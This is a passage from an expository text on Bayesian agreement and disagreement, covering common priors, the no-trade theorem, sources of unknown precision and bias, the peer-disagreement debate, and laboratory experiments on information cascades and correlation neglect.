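Being vague would not help A. *Disagreement is unpredictable* (Hanson 2002) proves that, with a common prior, a speaker cannot reliably tell a listener that the listener's later estimate will be above, or below, the speaker's current one. Suppose A planned to say "you will still be below me" whenever A's estimate was above 0.5. Over all such fields, A's estimates average 1.06, and so do the true yields. B's estimates after hearing the remark must have the same average, so they cannot all be below A's. For example, if A's estimate were 0.6, A would expect B to end up at about 0.9, and the remark would be wrong.

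The result holds even if B harvests another plot before replying, whereas new private evidence can stop a conversation from ever converging. Hanson therefore expects this result to be easier to test than theorems about where conversations end, though still difficult.

Similar reasoning rules out bets between people who share a prior. Suppose A offers B a fixed price for a contract that pays A the value of θ, and it is common knowledge that both expect to profit. A expects a gain in every case consistent with their common knowledge, so A gains on average across those cases, and so does B. But A's gain is B's loss, so under a single prior the two averages must add up to zero and can't both be positive. In 1982 Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey developed this idea into the no-trade theorem. If risk-averse traders have already made all the exchanges that suit their needs, new private information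 gives them no reason to trade with each other. People still trade to insure themselves or to raise cash, but purely speculative trade requires mistakes or different priors.

### Sources of unknown precision

So far, A has known how precise B's reading is. Suppose instead that B's noise variance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 100, and that A has no plots, only the prior, with mean 0 and variance 1. Across fields, B's readings would have a variance of 1.25 if B is precise and 101 if B is not. A reading of 5 is therefore about four and a half standard deviations from zero if B is precise, but only half a standard deviation if B is not.

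A's new estimate is a mixture of the two updates. With probability p that B is precise, given a reading of s, it is

p × 0.8s + (1 − p) × s/101

| B's reading | Probability that B is precise | A's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 86% | 0.69 |
| 2 | 65% | 1.05 |
| 3 | 20% | 0.51 |
| 4 | 1.6% | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.05% | 0.05 |

With known precision, a higher reading always produces a higher estimate. Here, the estimate is highest when the reading is about 2, and a more extreme reading mostly makes B seem less reliable. The reading can therefore no longer be inferred from the estimate, since an estimate of 0.51 could come from a reading of 3 or of 0.73.

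Public evidence can then move people's estimates further apart. Suppose C's earlier evidence points to a yield of 0 and D's to a yield of 4, each with a variance of 1, and both hear B's reading. If the reading is 2, each estimate moves 1.05 toward the other. If it is 5, C's estimate hardly moves and D's rises to 4.69, so the gap widens from 4 to 4.64.

This effect gives people a reason to seek out sources that agree with them. In *Optimal Echo Chambers* (Martinez and Tenev, 2020), a person can hear one report about an unknown number but cannot tell accurate sources from inaccurate ones. The person chooses how far the report may lie from their own expectation, and then hears one at random from within that range. If some sources are bad enough, a limited range is better than an unlimited one. In the example above, only half of all sources are precise, but they produce more than four in five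 of the readings within 2 of the listener's expectation. A very narrow range would be useless, because its reports could only repeat what the listener already thinks.

Martinez and Tenev show that removing this filter makes people's estimates less accurate on average, and can make people respond less to what they hear. Filtering can also narrow the spread of beliefs in a population, but it can increase misinformation at the extremes, since someone who starts far from the truth screens out the reports that would help most.

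It can be even harder to judge a source from other people's choices. *Learning about Informativeness* (Huang, 2024) studies people who choose one after another between two options, such as the two wheat varieties. Everyone's trials are either all informative or all pure noise, with equal probability. Farmers lose nothing by treating their trials as informative, because if the trials are noise, both varieties look equally good. An outsider sees only the choices and tries to work out whether the trials are informative.

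Suppose an informative trial has a variance of 1 and a mean of +1 or −1, depending on which variety is better, and a worthless trial has a mean of 0. If worthless trials have a variance of 2, they keep producing results extreme enough to end every run of identical choices, so the farmers never settle on a variety and the outsider eventually learns that the trials are worthless. If worthless trials have a variance of 1/2, the farmers can settle on one variety, and the outsider cannot tell whether their consensus is based on evidence or noise. In this case, farmers whose trials are informative still settle on the better variety, but they never become certain that it is better.

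The gap between private and public knowledge can be extreme. If worthless trials always give results within a narrow band around zero, almost every farmer with an informative trial can tell from its result that it is informative, but someone who sees only the farmers' choices never learns that these trials are informative.

Aumann's theorem still holds when precision is unknown. If C and D share a prior that covers B's precision, and exchange estimates until these are common knowledge, the estimates must be equal. But with ordinary contact, their estimates can differ for longer, and the estimate they eventually agree on may not reflect all their evidence.

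### A source with an unknown bias

With enough data, people can learn how noisy a source is, but they cannot always learn its constant bias. Suppose a test station publishes a long series of readings of the same field, each equal to θ + b plus independent noise, where b is the station's unknown bias. Suen (2025), in *Biased Information and Opinion Polarisation*, shows that people learn the sum θ + b but never θ and b separately, so their estimates of each continue to depend on what they believed at the start.

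For example, let the prior variance be 1 for the yield and 0.25 for the bias, with no correlation between them. When the long-run average differs from what someone expected, that person attributes four fifths of the surprise to the yield. The estimate settles at

μ0 + 0.8 × (long-run average − μ0 − expected bias)

with a variance of 0.2. An endless series of readings from this station is therefore worth exactly as much as one harvest of A's four plots.

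Now suppose C expects a yield of 0 and thinks the station overstates yields by 2, while D expects a yield of 1 and no bias. The readings settle at 1.5. C expected readings of 2, so C's estimate of the yield falls to −0.4. D expected readings of 1, so D's estimate rises to 1.4. The same data moved their estimates in opposite directions and widened the gap from 1 to 1.8. If both had known that the station was unbiased, they would have ended at 1.5.

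Disagreement about the bias is enough to cause this. Even if C and D had both expected a yield of 0, they would have ended 1.6 apart.

Some people may even take good news as bad news. Suen gives the example of a person who reads a glowing report about a vaccine in a news outlet they distrust, and who thinks the outlet exaggerates most when a vaccine is poor. For this person, as with the moisture meter, a higher figure mainly indicates a larger error. If the prior variances are 1 for the vaccine's quality and 4 for the outlet's bias, with a correlation of −0.8, then in the long run each point by which the reports exceed expectations lowers the person's estimate of the vaccine by a third of a point.

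C and D started with different priors. Two people with the same prior about both the yield and the bias would agree after seeing the same readings, though they would remain equally unsure. An unknown bias stops evidence from eliminating initial differences. A weaker form of uncertainty can have the same effect. *Fragility of Asymptotic Agreement under Bayesian Learning*, by Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, shows that people who are slightly unsure how signals relate to the state may learn exactly how often each signal occurs and still disagree substantially about what those frequencies mean.

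### Different starting beliefs

People with different priors can keep disagreeing even when everyone knows how precise and how biased each signal is. Suppose A's prior mean is 0 and B's is 0.8, with the usual precisions, and each knows the other's prior but thinks it says nothing about the yield. A's plots average 1 and B's plot shows 0.8. Each can recover the other's reading, so both use the same five plots, but they combine them with different priors. A's estimate ends at 0.80 and B's at 0.93. Both know that only their priors differ, so neither has a reason to change their estimate.

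Such people can predict the direction of their disagreement. Suppose a station with a known precision of 4 and no bias is about to publish a reading. A expects a reading of 0, which would bring B down from 0.8 to 0.16. B expects a reading of 0.8, which would bring A up from 0 to 0.64. Each can publicly predict that the other will move toward them, which people with a common prior can never do. *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* proves a general version of this, in which both people expect better information to reduce their disagreement. If the information were perfect, both would expect to end up agreeing, but they would predict different values for their shared belief.

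If people also differ in how confident they are, new evidence can increase their disagreement. Suppose C's prior has mean 0 and variance 1, D's has mean 1 and variance 1/4, and both see a signal s with precision 1. C's estimate becomes s/2 and D's becomes (4 + s)/5. These are equal only if s is about 2.67. Above that, C's estimate is higher than D's, and if s is above 6, they end up further apart than they started. In *Disliking to disagree*, Khalmetski, Le Quement and Hoffmann (2026) study a sender who wants to avoid visible disagreement, so passes on only signals near the point where the two estimates agree. That point is nearer to the more confident person's prior mean. They also find that a listener learns more from such a sender when their prior means are further apart.

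Communication suffers much more when people do not know each other's priors. In the model of Sethi and Yildiz (2009), in *Public Disagreement*, each person's first statement mixes a private prior mean with a private signal, and listeners cannot separate the two. Suppose n people have prior means that vary independently with a variance of 1, and each has a signal with variance n, so that all their signals together are worth one signal with a precision of 1. Person i's estimate is

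(nμ_i + s_i)/(n + 1)

A listener who multiplies another person's stated estimate by n + 1 gets that person's signal plus n times their unknown prior mean. As evidence about θ, this sum has an error variance of n² + n. With ten people, the other nine statements have a combined precision of 0.08, compared with 0.9 if everyone knew the priors. With a hundred people, the figures are 0.01 and 0.99. People in a large group therefore learn almost nothing from one another and end up disagreeing nearly as much as they did at the start.

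Talking for longer helps if the priors are correlated but not if they are independent, because then anyone could work out the second round of statements from the first. With correlated priors, people's reactions to others reveal what they assumed about the others' priors, and this reveals their own. Sethi and Yildiz prove that, except in special cases, everyone eventually recovers all the signals. They treat this as a benchmark because it demands great statistical skill, and they expect real conversations to stop well short of it.

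They also suggest that people learn how others think by living alongside them. Suppose that members of two groups know only the priors within their own group. Members of the smaller group can then interpret fewer public statements, so for a time their beliefs track the truth less closely, even though their signals are just as precise. In a later paper, *Communication with Unknown Perspectives* (Sethi and Yildiz, 2016), people choose whom to listen to and must weigh how much a person knows against how well they understand that person's outlook.

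Sethi and Yildiz use the murder trial of O. J. Simpson as an example of public disagreement. In a survey during jury selection in 1994, 54 percent of white respondents and 10 percent of black respondents thought Simpson was guilty or probably guilty. By the closing arguments, after months of evidence that everyone could follow, the figures were 70 and 12 percent. After the acquittal and the public reaction to it, they were 63 and 15 percent. Different priors would fit this pattern, but so would different experiences of the police, which would count as private information, and the survey data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

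### Whether rational people can have different priors

That ambiguity is part of why economists still dispute the common prior. Morris considers the argument that people with common priors could never publicly disagree. Apparently rational people often do, so a theory that rules out such disagreement will miss important features of the world. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, defends the assumption by contrasting probabilities with tastes. He argues that nobody can have an unbiased taste, but people can try to make unbiased probability estimates, ask experts for them, and criticize each other for wishful thinking. He concludes that people who have always had exactly the same information have no rational basis for different probabilities.

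Aumann's other reason is practical. With a common prior, every difference in belief comes from a difference in information, which is often what an economist wants to study. Without a common prior, almost any behaviour may fit the model. Aumann describes a game in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, yet with different priors both players can expect to win 3. *Common Knowledge and Disparate Priors* disputes the broader claim that anything can happen once priors differ, and looks for results that still hold.

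A traditional reply to worries about priors is that all reasonable priors lead to similar conclusions after enough observations. According to Aumann, the statistician Leonard Savage liked to make this point. It fails in the test station example, where C and D saw unlimited data and ended further apart.

Hanson (2006), in *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, argues for common priors by considering how people come to have their priors. Suppose a gene makes some people optimistic, and siblings A and B had the same chance of inheriting it. Only B did, so B's prior mean for the wheat yield is 0.8 and A's is 0. Hanson defines a sibling's *pre-prior* as the beliefs that sibling would hold before learning which prior they would receive. To be consistent, a sibling's actual prior should be what the pre-prior would become on learning which priors the siblings had received. If B thinks that who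 inherited the gene is unrelated to wheat yields, learning who did should not change B's expectation of the yield, so B cannot consistently keep the extra 0.8.

People who hold different priors must therefore disagree about how those priors arose. B must believe that B would have received a high prior only where yields really were more likely to be high, and that A's prior tracks yields only as far as it tracks B's. Hanson finds little scientific support for such beliefs, since neither genetic inheritance nor the way children copy adults gives reason to think that one person's prior is a better guide to the facts than another's. Hanson's blog post *Rationality Requires Common Priors* adds that people are not free to vary their probabilities as they vary their preferences, because saying that an event is unlikely means something different from saying that it matters little. Aumann makes a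 similar point.

Hanson's argument is strong against anyone who attributes a disagreement to temperament or upbringing. It is weaker against people who think their training made them better judges, because they dispute the symmetry the argument relies on. The argument also does not establish that people share a pre-prior, since two people could each be consistent and still hold incompatible theories of how their priors arose.

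### Equal weight and total evidence

Philosophers usually discuss a narrower case, in which two people with the same evidence and equal ability reach different conclusions and have no special reason to think that either slipped on this occasion. Philosophers call such people *epistemic peers*.

According to Adam Elga's equal weight view, peers who disagree should set aside their own reasoning about the disputed question. Each should be as confident of being right as they would have been before working out an answer, had they known that the two of them would disagree. For peers, that probability is one half. In David Christensen's best-known example, two friends often split restaurant bills in their heads and have equally good records. This time, one calculates that each person's share is $43 and the other gets $45. Christensen holds that both should become about equally confident in the two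 answers, and that neither can dismiss the other's answer just because their own calculation contradicts it.

Two Bayesians with the same prior and evidence would reach the same figure, so they could never disagree in this way. To represent peers in the Gaussian model, we have to treat each person's calculation as a noisy signal of the figure that the evidence supports. Suppose A and B both have the data from A's four plots, and each works out the estimate by hand with an independent error of variance 0.04. A gets 0.9 and B gets 0.5. The two figures get equal weight because their errors have the same variance. The best estimate is 0.68, slightly below the midpoint of 0.7 because of the prior.

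When A and B harvested separate plots, matching estimates could make both more optimistic. Here, if both calculate 0.9, the best estimate is 0.88, because the second calculation only checks the first.

The restaurant bill shows that the analogy is imperfect. The Gaussian model would combine $43 and $45 into $44, which neither friend has any reason to believe, because arithmetic mistakes are not normally distributed. On the equal weight view, each friend should instead consider $43 and $45 equally likely.

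People who were equally reliable beforehand also need not get equal weight once their estimates are known. Suppose A and B each have a reading whose variance is equally likely to be 0.25 or 100. If A reads 1 and B reads 5, the average is 3, but Bayes' rule gives 0.71, because the prior makes it far more likely that B's reading is the inaccurate one. Defenders of equal weight can accept this, because there can be reasons to discount an answer that don't depend on the disputed calculation. For example, if a friend says that each share of a restaurant bill is $450, more than the whole table owes, anyone can reject that answer without relying on their own calculation of the shares.

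Elga doubts that large moral and political disputes involve peers in this sense. The two sides usually disagree about many related questions, so they have no agreed record from which to estimate each other's precision.

On Thomas Kelly's total evidence view, what each person should believe depends on the original evidence as well as on the two opinions. Suppose A's plots support 0.8, but A miscalculates and gets 1.5, and B gets 1.7. Splitting the difference gives 1.6, but Kelly denies that two mistakes can make that estimate reasonable. If only one of them had misread the evidence, Kelly thinks the other could be right to move less. But he accepts that the agreement of many independent peers can outweigh one's own reading of the evidence.

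In the Gaussian model, this resembles unequal precision. Someone who reasoned well has, in effect, a more precise reading and should move less, and someone whose calculation was certainly free of error should not move at all. But A and B do not know which of them reasoned well, and the weights in the model can depend only on what the agents know, so two people with equal records and equally plausible figures must treat each other symmetrically. Kelly's view, unlike Christensen's, requires the quality of someone's reasoning to make a difference even when that person cannot detect it. The mathematics cannot settle whether Kelly or Christensen is right about what makes a belief reasonable.

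### Combining evidence instead of opinions

Peers can avoid much of this problem if they can compare their evidence. Babic, Gaba and colleagues (2025), in *Resolute and Correlated Bayesians*, call this the evidence-first method. For example, if Ahmed has seen 30 heads in 100 tosses of a coin and Beatrice has seen 3 heads in 10, both estimate the chance of heads at 0.3. Averaging their estimates also gives 0.3, but does not show how readily the group should change its mind. That depends on the amount of evidence behind the estimate, which Babic and colleagues call its *resilience*. Resilience corresponds to precision in the Gaussian model.

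Their method adds up the evidence and subtracts the overlap, so that nothing counts twice. In their main example, Ahmed and Beatrice are on a committee that wants to hire a television producer. Both start with a uniform prior on the producer's success rate. Ahmed knows of eight of the producer's shows, six of them successes, and estimates the rate at 0.7. Beatrice also knows of eight, but only two were successes, which gives 0.3. When they compare lists, they find that two failures appear on both. Together they know of 14 different shows, eight of them successes, so the group's estimate is 9/16, or 0.56. Averaging their two estimates gives 0.5, which is too low because it counts the shared failures twice.

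A weighted average is correct when little of the evidence overlaps and the prior has almost no weight, as in the Gaussian model with a flat prior.

If people cannot reconstruct their evidence, the method still limits what the group can reasonably believe. For two people with equal resilience and estimates p1 and p2, where p1 is the lower, Babic and colleagues show that the combined estimate lies between

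p2/(2 − p1) and (p1 + p2)/(1 + p2)

For estimates of 0.3 and 0.7, this range runs from 0.41 to 0.59. If both people say 0.97, it runs from 0.94 to 0.98. The combined figure is below 0.97 if they saw the same successes but different failures, and above 0.97 if they saw the same failures but different successes.

The method requires the group to agree on what to believe before seeing any evidence. This is a weaker condition than a full common prior, but it leaves out people like C and D. If peers have exactly the same evidence, the method returns the figure that this evidence supports and gives their opinions no weight, which is closer to Kelly's view than to Elga's.

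The philosopher Thomas Mulligan also argues that philosophers should not commit in advance to one rule, whether moving toward a peer or standing firm, because a Bayesian model of the particular case can recommend either. The wheat exchanges support this, since A should sometimes adopt B's figure and sometimes move away from it.

### Doubting one's own reasoning

This approach has the most trouble with cases where people doubt their own reasoning. A perfect Bayesian is certain of every mathematical truth, so it can never wonder whether 4/5 is really 0.8. But when two friends calculate each person's share of a bill and get different answers, each has to consider whether they made a mistake, even though they agree about the bill and the rules of arithmetic.

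One reply is to treat one's own reasoning as a measuring instrument, as in the example where A calculated 0.9 and B calculated 0.5. The model can then represent special reasons for self-doubt. If A slept badly and knows that this raises the variance of A's error from 0.04 to 0.16, the best estimate falls from 0.68 to 0.56, much closer to B's 0.5. The model can also explain why A gains little by redoing the calculation in the same way. If the errors in A's two attempts have a correlation of 0.8, the two attempts together give only as much information as 1.1 independent attempts. A calculator or a different method would provide a much better check.

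This reply has a limit, because combining 0.9 and 0.5 also takes reasoning. If A is too tired to trust the first calculation, A may also get the weights wrong. A defender of the model can answer that the second task is often easier than the first. Taking a midpoint is easier than averaging four plots and allowing for the prior, just as noticing that $450 is more than the whole bill is easier than dividing the bill.

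Another reply is that the model sets a standard and does not describe what people do. It gives the figure that A and B are trying to calculate and would reach if they made no mistakes. That is a good reason to go back to the data when they can. It is less useful when they cannot, because imperfect reasoners cannot work out how much to trust themselves from a standard that assumes perfect reasoning. For that, they each need a record of their own and their colleague's past errors on questions whose answers they have since learned.

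## Laboratory tests of how people weigh others

In a laboratory, the experimenter picks the unknown quantity, tells everyone the prior and generates signals of a chosen precision, and so can calculate the Bayesian answer to every question. The experimenter can therefore tell whether people made the best use of what they knew, which an outsider usually can't do when, for example, a farmer copies a neighbour's sowing rate. The experimenter can also give people a long record of each other's past errors, which colleagues rarely have, and can change one thing at a time, such as whether people see each other's choices.

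The signals in these experiments are rarely normally distributed. Most researchers use coloured balls drawn from an urn, which anyone can understand. With two possible urns, the experiment tests the model in which farmers choose between two wheat varieties, and each ball adds a fixed amount to the log-likelihood ratio. This design can show whether people give others too much or too little weight, but it can't test the exact weights of the Gaussian model. A few experiments come closer by using normal or nearly normal signals and letting participants answer with any number.

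### Following others when it pays

In Anderson and Holt's *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997), each person privately saw a coloured ball drawn from one of two urns. People then took turns publicly predicting which urn it was, and earned money if they were right. If the early predictions agree, later people should repeat them whatever ball they see. These rational cascades formed in most of the periods in which the early predictions made them possible. Hung and Plott (2001), in *Information Cascades*, replicated the experiment and also observed substantial cascades when people had an incentive to conform.

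People who make identical predictions one after another may still be using their own information. In *Distinguishing Informational Cascades from Herd Behavior in the Laboratory*, Boğaçhan Çelen and Kariv (2004) therefore replaced the balls with uniformly distributed signals, kept the choice between two options, and asked people for their beliefs. The reported beliefs help distinguish a cascade from a herd in which a strong enough signal could still change someone's choice.

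*Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pools 13 cascade experiments to test whether people copy others as often as they should. The pooled data show how often each private signal was wrong after each sequence of earlier choices, and therefore what people would have gained by going against it. This accounts for the mistakes that earlier participants actually made, so someone who correctly expected those mistakes would pass the test.

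When people should have followed others against their own signal, most did not. The average participant went against the signal only if the odds that it was wrong were above 2 to 1, although any odds above 1 to 1 should have been enough. In Weizsacker's (2008) working paper, people in these situations earned 53 percent of the possible payoffs, only slightly more than they would have earned by choosing at random.

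Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012), in *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, showed that Weizsäcker's statistical method exaggerated how often people fail to follow others when they should. Weizsäcker estimated the quality of the signals from the pooled data, although the participants knew it exactly. In situations that occurred only a few times, the private signals may by chance have been wrong unusually often, and people are then counted as mistaken for reasonably trusting them. Ziegelmeyer and colleagues simulated players who had correct expectations and responded strongly to payoffs. Under Weizsäcker's method, these players appeared to choose correctly in 61 percent of the cases where they should have gone against their signals, compared with 88 percent when the true signal quality was used.

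Ziegelmeyer and colleagues then reanalysed 30,683 decisions by 2,948 people, nearly all from Weizsäcker's data. When following others was best, people did so 60 percent of the time, compared with Weizsäcker's estimate of 44 percent. They went against their own signal only when the odds against it reached about 3 to 2. When following their own signal was best, they did so 92 percent of the time, so some bias toward private information remains.

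People earned 87 percent of what the best choice would have paid when they should have followed others, and 93 percent when they should have followed their own signal. If the best choice is right 65 percent of the time, tossing a coin earns 77 percent as much, so the 87 percent is less impressive than it looks. However, a single experiment by the same three researchers, with almost 20,000 decisions, found almost no bias toward private signals.

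### Counting the same source twice

People who give others too little weight in a cascade experiment may still give one source too much. Enke and Zimmermann (2019), in *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation*, tested this with a problem like that of farmer 4, who saw the choices of farmers 1, 2 and 3. Four computers each drew a signal of a hidden number from an approximately normal distribution. Participants saw the first computer's signal and three reports, each averaging that signal with one other computer's.

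If the four signals are 12, 4, 8 and 8, the reports are 8, 10 and 10. A participant can double each report and subtract 12 to recover the hidden signals, and the average of all four signals is 8. Someone who averages the four visible figures (12, 8, 10 and 10) gets 10, because the first computer's signal has five eighths of the weight instead of a quarter.

Each version of the experiment had about 47 participants. Those who saw four independent signals typically answered almost correctly. With overlapping reports, the median participant's answer was about two thirds of the way from the correct answer to the naive one, or about 9.4 in this example. Higher payments made little difference, but in a simpler version of the task the median participant made no error. Enke and Zimmermann also found large and systematic differences between people.

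Overlap does more harm when people learn from each other over several rounds. Eyster, Rabin and Weizsäcker (2018), in *An Experiment on Social Mislearning*, gave each of 168 students signals equal to the number of heads minus the number of tails in 100 simulated coin flips. The distribution of each signal is very close to normal, with mean 0 and standard deviation 10. Participants saw all earlier entries, but not the signals behind them, and had to enter the sum of their own signal and everyone's earlier signals. A perfect entry earned £24, and each unit of error cost 25 pence. A Bayesian would add independent signals in the same way, so the task tests how people interpret each other's choices without also testing their statistical skill.

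Half of the students moved one at a time. They only had to add their own signal to the previous entry, and 75 percent did so. Most errors among the rest were toward over-counting. These errors stayed in the running total, so after the third period only 17 percent of entries were exactly right. Participants still earned more by learning from others, averaging £18.25 instead of the £16.99 they would have earned from their own signals alone.

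The other half moved four at a time. In period 3, they should have added their own signal to the four entries from period 2 and subtracted three times the sum of the period 1 entries, because each period 2 entry already included that sum. About 35 percent did this. In periods 4 to 6, where the correct rule is more complicated, only 10 percent followed it. On average, participants counted the period 1 signals three times in period 3 and almost 20 times in period 6. By then, the true totals were usually less than 70 in absolute value, but the average entry was over 600.

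Participants in this version earned £14.93 on average and would have earned £18.32 by ignoring everyone else. Even those who understood the problem could make large errors. The Bayesian rule for period 6 multiplies the entries from period 1 by 81 and those from period 2 by −27, so it also multiplies any mistakes in them. In one game, a participant applied the rule perfectly but entered −2,046 instead of the right answer, −2, because they wrongly assumed that everyone else had followed the rule too.

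### Copying people who have seen the same data

The students in Eyster and colleagues' experiment could see others' entries but not the signals behind them. If everyone sees every signal, a Bayesian has no reason to look at others' choices. Agranov, Lopez-Moctezuma and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Through Imitation*, found that people in that situation still do better when they can see others' choices.

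Their 606 participants guessed whether an urn held six red balls and four green ones or the reverse. Each game lasted 20 rounds, and everyone privately drew one ball per round and guessed again in the next round. One randomly chosen guess paid $20 if right and $5 if wrong. The table shows the main treatments, in which participants played in groups of eight unless they saw only their own balls. Another 156 people played in groups of four.

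| What participants saw | Participants | Bayesian success rate in round 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Their own balls | 80 | 81% |
| Their own balls and everyone's guesses | 136 | 90% |
| Everyone's balls | 82 | Over 99% |
| Everyone's balls and everyone's guesses | 152 | Over 99% |

Participants who saw everyone's balls and guesses guessed correctly about 5 percentage points more often, on average, than those who saw only everyone's balls. They also agreed with each other more. Both groups did much worse than a Bayesian would, especially when the balls were nearly balanced. When one colour led by no more than 14 balls, which Agranov and colleagues call weak evidence, 73 percent of people who saw only the balls chose the leading colour, compared with 79 percent of those who also saw the guesses.

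The guesses helped because people make different mistakes when keeping a tally. For the same reason, A's calculation helped B when both had data from the same four plots.

People relied on the guesses mainly when they needed them. If the evidence was strong, participants followed it almost regardless of what the others did. Agranov and colleagues capture this with a simple formula. Let n be the number of balls a person has seen and M the number of red balls minus the number of green ones. The person recalls one other participant's last guess, and A is +1 if that guess was red and −1 if it was green. The log-odds that the person guesses red are

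βM/n^ψ + γA

For people who saw everything, the estimates are β = 1.27, γ = 0.65 and ψ = 0.63. Suppose they have seen 64 balls and red leads by four. A Bayesian would put the probability of the red urn at 84 percent and would always guess red. The formula gives a participant a 74 percent chance of guessing red after recalling that the other person guessed red, and a 43 percent chance after recalling a green guess. If red leads by 20, the chances are 93 and 77 percent, so the other person's guess changes the probability about half as much. Because ψ is above zero, the same lead counts for less when people have seen more balls, although only the lead matters to a Bayesian.

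Participants who scored higher on a short reasoning test used the balls better, but high and low scorers both followed others when the evidence was weak. Low scorers who followed others more than the median low scorer were right 86 percent of the time, and the other low scorers were right 70 percent of the time. For high scorers, the figures were 91 and 81 percent. Participants chose how much to follow others, so part of these gaps may exist because more attentive participants followed more.

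The overall advantage of 5 points has a standard error of 2.8 points, so it is not firmly established. Only three sessions showed people the balls without the guesses, and all three were online, while half of the sessions that showed both were in a laboratory. Agranov and colleagues found very similar behaviour online and in the laboratory among people who saw both. In an earlier experiment by Piotr Evdokimov and Umberto Garfagnini, people were in pairs, so each had only one other person's tally to copy, and they did not guess significantly better when they could see each other's choices.

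Showing people the others' guesses as well as their own balls improved their success rate by about 8 points, and showing them everyone's balls instead of the guesses improved it by about 8 more. Groups of eight did 6.5 points better than groups of four when people saw everyone's balls, but no better when they saw only each other's guesses. This is consistent with the theorem that limits how fast groups of any size can learn from choices, but the theorem concerns the very long run. In round 20, Bayesians who guess whatever looks best at the time would still do better in larger groups, being right 90 percent of the time in groups of eight and 86 percent in groups of four.

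### Advice from better and worse informed partners

In Agranov and colleagues' experiment, everyone's balls were equally informative. *Not Learning from Others* (Conlon, Mani and colleagues, 2026) varied how much each person knew. Pairs of participants guessed how many of the 20 balls in an urn were red, with every number from 4 to 16 equally likely. Each partner drew 1, 5 or 9 balls with replacement. The number of draws plays the role of precision, although the signals are not normal.

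For example, someone who draws a single red ball should guess 12. If their partner has drawn nine balls, three of them red, the pair has four reds in ten draws, and the best guess falls to 8. The partner, who has nine tenths of the evidence, should barely change their guess.

Conlon and colleagues ran their first experiment with 500 participants in Chennai, India. They compared how participants used a partner's draws with how they used a second set of their own. Partners shared their earnings equally, so neither had a reason to mislead the other. The researchers measured how much a participant's guess changed for each extra red ball, counting a white ball as minus one. A Bayesian would change the guess by about 0.72 per red ball.

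| Source of the second set of draws | Change in the guess |
|---|---|
| Own draws | 0.52 |
| Partner's draws, learned in a discussion | 0.24 |
| Partner's draws, reported by the experimenter | 0.07 |

In another round, the experimenter told people their partner's guess and the number of draws behind it, which is what A needs to interpret B's estimate. People were 85 percent less sensitive to their partner's information than to their own, about the same as when they learned the partner's actual draws.

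They also gained little from better informed partners. Each extra ball they drew themselves in a second set raised their expected earnings by 3.31 rupees. Each extra ball their partner drew raised their expected earnings by 0.57 rupees after a discussion, and by 0.50 rupees when the experimenter reported the draws.

### Why people discount others

Doubts about other people's accuracy or honesty, which are a good reason to give their estimates less weight, can't explain the results in Chennai, because the experimenter reported the partner's draws and drawing a ball takes no skill. In one round of a second experiment, with 292 people, participants sat beside their partner and watched the draws. They were still 41 percent less sensitive to these draws than to their own. The pandemic ended this experiment before it reached its planned 800 participants, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

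A third experiment was run online with 4,489 people in Britain and the United States. They were 17 percent less sensitive to a partner's draws than to their own, a much smaller gap than in Chennai. Doubling the payments didn't reduce the gap, nor did telling people that their partner would not be guessing. Most participants seemed unaware of the bias. About 77 percent said they had treated both sets of draws equally, but on average these people were 15 percent less sensitive to their partner's. Forgetting may explain some of the gap, which was 9 percent among people who could recall both sets exactly.

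Participants normally clicked a button to draw their own balls. When the balls instead appeared without a click and only a label showed whose they were, the gap shrank to 4 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Doing something to obtain information seems to make people rely on it more.

Overconfidence may also affect how people interpret others' judgments. In *Information redundancy neglect versus overconfidence*, Angrisani, Guarino and colleagues had people take turns stating their beliefs about a good's value on a continuous scale. People who overlook repeated information should give the earliest signals too much weight, while overconfident people should underrate others' information relative to their own. The results fitted overconfidence better.

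How much people discount others' predictions also depends on whether their own information conflicts with them. In a 2022 experiment by Roberta De Filippis and co-authors, the second person in a sequence made two predictions on a continuous scale, one after seeing the first person's prediction and another after receiving a private signal. People gave the signal the Bayesian weight if it confirmed their own earlier prediction, but too much weight if it contradicted it. A general preference for one's own information would affect both cases, so it would not explain the difference by itself. Doubt about the other person would explain it if a contrary signal made that person seem less reliable, as an extreme reading did in the earlier example of a source with unknown precision.

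### Whether the two errors are compatible

The same person can give each report too little weight and still fail to notice that several reports contain the same signal. In the example of the four farmers with equally precise trials, a naive farmer 4 who sees all three predecessors counts farmer 1's trial three times. This farmer might also give each predecessor's choice half the weight it seems to deserve.

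| Trial | Bayesian weight | Weight given by farmer 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer 1 | 25% | 43% |
| Farmer 2 | 25% | 14% |
| Farmer 3 | 25% | 14% |
| Farmer 4 | 25% | 29% |

Farmer 4 relies too much on their own trial and too little on the other three combined, but farmer 1's trial still has far too much influence. If more people had copied farmer 1, the repetition of that trial would outweigh farmer 4's discounting of others, and farmer 4 would rely too much on the others overall.

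In *Belief Formation Under Signal Correlation*, Hossain and Okui found that subjects overvalued signals with moderate or strong correlation but undervalued signals with weak correlation. Ignoring correlation can only make people overvalue signals, so it can't explain the undervaluing. Hossain and Okui attribute that to *overprecision*, the belief that signals are more precise than they are.

For example, someone with the usual prior has harvested one plot of wheat, whose true precision is 1, and is considering harvesting a second. They think each plot has a precision of 4 and the errors are independent, so they expect the second plot to cut their squared error from 1/5 to 1/9, a gain of 0.089. The true gain is 0.125 if the noise correlation is 0.2, so they undervalue the plot, and 0.071 if the correlation is 0.5, so they overvalue it.

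The evidence suggests that people over-count mainly because they fail to trace common sources. Enke and Zimmermann's participants mostly avoided the error when the task was simple, and so did Eyster and colleagues' students when they moved one at a time. Higher pay did not have this effect. Distrust of others can't be the cause, because it would make entries too cautious, and the students who moved four at a time made entries that were far too extreme.

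Those students seemed to suspect that others were making mistakes. Eyster and colleagues compared a model in which people assume that earlier entries are correct with one in which they allow for random, normally distributed errors. Allowing for errors improved the fit when four people moved at a time but worsened it when people moved one at a time. The students still over-counted. When four moved at a time, the median student inferred a total from earlier entries that was 2.82 times the average entry in the previous period, while the median correct ratio was 0.63.

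## Field evidence from forecasters, markets and farmers

Outside the laboratory, researchers can record an analyst's published forecast and, later, the outcome, but not the evidence behind the forecast or how precise that evidence is. An analyst whose forecast is close to everyone else's may be copying them, may know little, or may have found the same evidence independently. Researchers therefore have to infer how much weight people give to their own evidence and to other people from patterns in their forecasts, choices and errors.

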